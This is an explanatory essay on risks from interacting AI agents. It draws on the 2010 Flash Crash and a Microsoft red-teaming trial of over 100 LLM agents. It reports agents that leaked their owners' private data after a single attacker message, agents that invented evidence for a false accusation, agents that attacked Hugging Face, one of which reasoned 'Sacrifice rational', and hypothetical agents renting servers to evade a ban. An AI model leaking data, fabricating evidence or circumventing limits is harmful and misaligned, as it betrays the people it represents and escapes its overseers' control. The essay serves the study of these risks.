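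### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets had many interacting programs long before language models existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes, then regained nearly all of them within fifteen minutes, though no news explained the swing.

Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account of the crash, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. One contract was worth a little over $50,000.

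| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | In an already nervous market, a mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Other traders buy E-minis and sell the matching shares, which carries the fall into the stock market. |
| 2:45:28 | Standing offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds. |
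| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini steadies and then recovers. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price, and so are most shares. |

The consulting firm Accenture's shares, for example, fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51, all within four minutes.

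The selling program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume without bringing in a new long-term buyer.

A simplified model shows why this combination is dangerous. Let B be the number of contracts that everyone else trades each minute for their own reasons. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, its sales in the next are

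0.09(B + kS)

and they settle at 0.09B/(1 − 0.09k), provided that 0.09k is less than 1. With B at 10,000, the program ends up selling about 990 contracts a minute if nobody resells them (k = 1), and 9,000 a minute if each changes hands ten times. At twelve times there is no level at which its sales settle, and they keep growing. In the model, neither the program nor the traders have to change their rules for this to happen. It is enough that the traders resell more often.

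Kirilenko and colleagues similarly found in the trading records that the relationship between high-frequency traders' purchases and price movements was the same during the crash as on the three days before. Someone who had studied these traders on 5 May would have described their behaviour correctly and still had no warning of the crash. High-frequency traders and slower intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order to sell 75,000.

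The crash was emergent in the sense that matters for safety testing, because it depended on the traders' effects on one another and none of them had planned it. It also involved an ordinary flaw in a single program. The selling program's instructions set no minimum price, and a reviewer who read them could have objected to that.

#### Disputes over the cause

In 2015, the American government alleged that Navinder Sarao, a London trader, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every order in the E-mini market to the millisecond. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They found the official explanation consistent with the data,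 and built a simulation in which a large sell order in similar conditions produced a crash.

Nanex, a market-data company, disputed the official account on different grounds, arguing that the mutual fund company never placed orders that would execute immediately. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study which found that half of the mutual fund company's orders were of this kind.

The cause of the recovery is less certain. According to the official account, the five-second halt ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues point out that reports of some share trades had been reaching the market later and later since about the time the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started to label these reports as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could no longer trust the prices, and returned once they could see from the labels which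 ones to ignore. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the halt may also have been necessary.

Causes are easier to establish in experiments with groups of LLM agents than after a real failure, because researchers can rerun an experiment with one factor removed. Nobody can rerun the flash crash of 6 May 2010 to see what would have happened without the sell order or the trading halt.

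### Whether correction can keep up

The exchange's software triggered the halt automatically, as it did whenever a cascade of stop orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level) would otherwise have moved the E-mini outside its permitted range of six index points in either direction. During the halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

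No person could have understood the situation and stepped in during those few seconds. The safeguard could act because the exchange had installed it beforehand, knew which quantity to watch, and was the only place where the contract traded. But it covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after the halt ended. Agents that work through email, websites and other companies' software have no single exchange that can halt them all.

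How quickly a failure must be stopped depends on how it spreads. Suppose a harmful message takes five minutes to pass from one agent to the next. If each recipient forwards it to one other agent, twelve more agents have received it after an hour. If each forwards it to two new agents, 4,096 receive it in the last five minutes of that hour. If the message were stopped after half an hour, the last wave would reach only 64 agents. A rule that no message may travel more than six steps would have the same effect, without anyone needing to notice the problem first.

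Harm also differs in how far people can undo it. In the Flash Crash, most share prices were back to normal within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled many of the most extreme trades. An explosion, by contrast, does permanent damage. The third premise is most worrying where a system combines fast spread with permanent damage, and the Flash Crash is an example only of fast spread.

### A test of more than 100 agents

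Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes a trial on LLM agents that had been dealing with one another for weeks. More than 100 of them, running on models from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class, used an internal platform with a forum, private messages, a market and a reputation score. Each represented a person. Microsoft's testers then played the attacker, and four things went wrong:

- **Private data leaked from agent to agent.** One message got each of the six agents in a test group to disclose its owner's data and pass the message on. It circulated for over twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how much they could do.
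- **A false accusation grew.** It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. One that called it a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.
- **Checking with others failed.** Agents that looked for confirmation of a request found it from accounts that the same attacker controlled.
- **The source disappeared.** When an agent passed on a request in its own words, the next agent could not see who had started it.

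Some agents also developed defences without being asked. One began regularly posting warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Several refused to accept agreement among their peers as proof.

The trial is good evidence of coupling, because a single message or post changed what many other agents did. It is weaker evidence of emergence, because the leak followed a plan that the attacker had put in the first message. This resembles the case in which one agent's plan directs the rest. The invented evidence is a better candidate for emergence, since it went beyond what the attacker had supplied.

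Microsoft claims that testing agents in isolation could not reproduce any of these attacks. But a tester could check each step by sending simulated messages to one agent. Microsoft doesn't report how often the defences worked, so the trial can't show whether such a network becomes safer or more dangerous over time.

### Who controls the whole

Microsoft could reconstruct what happened because it ran the platform and could trace messages across it. The fourth premise is false of such a system, at least when it comes to seeing the whole. It was also false of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which all belonged to OpenAI. OpenAI had the power to intervene but did not recognise the danger in time.

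The premise is more plausible when agents have different owners. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He thinks markets, where different institutions hold different powers, offer a better model. The Flash Crash partly supports him. The exchange could halt trading and regulators could demand records, but the regulators took almost five months to publish their findings.

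Laws tend to address one system at a time. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* compares the European Union's AI Act, which focuses on evaluating individual models, with the banking rules before the financial crisis, which covered individual banks but neglected the connections between them. It adds that liability law is designed for cases with one actor, one action and one harm, and is difficult to apply to a harm that results from thousands of exchanges.

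### Goals that no member has

Nobody wanted the Flash Crash. Emergent agency would be stranger, because the group would act as if it had a goal that none of its members had. Hammond and colleagues distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent goals, and the evidence for the two is very different.

There is good evidence for emergent capabilities. Baronchelli, in *AI: the swarm is here*, observes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no commander with a full picture of the operation, because their message board turned each local discovery into a common resource. (The teamwork was partly a product of OpenAI's training.)

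It is harder to establish that a group has a goal. In behavioural terms, a group has a goal if it keeps bringing about the same result and changes its methods when something gets in the way. This doesn't require consciousness or a central mind. The goal is emergent only if it is absent from every member's instructions, messages and reasoning.

Suppose three agents run a company's data centre. One gives more work to projects that report success, one writes the reports, and one orders new servers when the existing ones are busy. None of them aims to enlarge the data centre, but it will probably grow, because good reports bring more work and more work brings more servers. So far this is only a feedback loop, which would stall if the company banned new orders. If the agents responded to the ban by renting servers elsewhere, the group would begin to look as though it were pursuing growth.

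Even that would not settle the question, because an agent told to relieve busy servers might rent more simply to do its own task. An investigator would have to test each agent separately on the same obstacle. If each agent works out its part of the solution in order to do its own task, the agents' individual goals explain the behaviour. An adaptation that serves growth but that none of the agents' tasks explains would be evidence of a group goal, especially if it continued after someone replaced the agents one by one.

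Returning to the same state after a disturbance is also not enough. Groups in the naming game return to their favoured word by following one fixed rule, without looking for new methods.

The Hugging Face attack fails on a different point, because a member held the group's goal. Some agents accepted the end of their own run to get information for the others. War on the Rocks quotes one that concluded, "Sacrifice rational." That agent had worked out for itself that helping the group made sense.

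### When restraint is a disadvantage

Severe harm may also become more likely because competition changes which agents people use. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch, which may lead fewer boats to turn back next time.

Bariach and Law apply this to AI agents, whose restraint may likewise lose their owners business. Legal rules and reputation make restraint worthwhile for people at least some of the time, but they argue that agents don't yet have a comparable "social fabric". They call the result "unruly swarms", groups whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict from how each agent was aligned. They accept that making individual agents safe is still essential and makes the whole group safer, but they want equal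 investment in the rules and incentives that govern how agents interact.

A small advantage can be enough to make a behaviour spread if the advantage persists. If one in ten of the captains who turned back stops doing so each season, fewer than half the fleet will heed the warning after six seasons. In the simulation where users copied whoever earned more, most users in large groups also ended up with selfish programs. How much this spread matters depends on the harm. If ten boats are enough to kill the whales, the whales are in danger even when the other ninety turn back.

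The argument assumes that restraint lowers earnings, that owners copy the winners and that nobody enforces the rules. Each assumption can be wrong. If ignoring a warning earns a captain an extra 100 and inspectors catch one boat in five, a fine above 500 makes turning back more profitable on average. Customers may also pay more for an agent they can trust with their money.

Microsoft's trial suggests that a social fabric can begin to form among agents, and that an attacker can use it. The agents had a reputation score, and some adopted a norm of privacy without any enforcement. But the votes that were meant to keep order also helped spread a false accusation.

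### The sceptical case

Sceptics can accept every mechanism described here and still doubt that any of them leads to catastrophe.

Much of the evidence comes from artificial games. An agent that picks the letter M for points loses nothing by following the others. An agent that runs a pumping station has instructions, alarms and physical limits that could outweigh the influence of its peers. The games are good evidence that peer influence exists, but they provide very little evidence of how often it would prevail in a working system.

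Many of the models are also old or small. Newer ones may be harder to mislead, but greater ability can also make agents better at acting together. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were among the most capable of their time.

A third reason for doubt is that people build limits into critical systems. The Flash Crash ended within minutes, and the limits on Microsoft's agents stopped the leaking message without human intervention. Macmillan-Scott, Gavenčiak and colleagues even argue that combining many agents can improve safety, if developers restrict what each agent can do and keep the combination easy to understand. Such limits have to cover the right quantity, though, since a cap on each agent's spending doesn't stop the agents from pushing up a price together.

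Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to interaction among AI agents. This is evidence against the claim that disaster is close to certain, but it can't rule out a substantial risk, because large groups of capable agents are so new. If the chance of a catastrophe were 10% a year, there would still be an 81% chance of two years passing without one.

Near misses would be more informative because they should be much more common. If operators recorded each time an automatic limit stopped a group of agents, and how far the problem had spread by then, a few years of records could show whether such events were becoming larger or more frequent.
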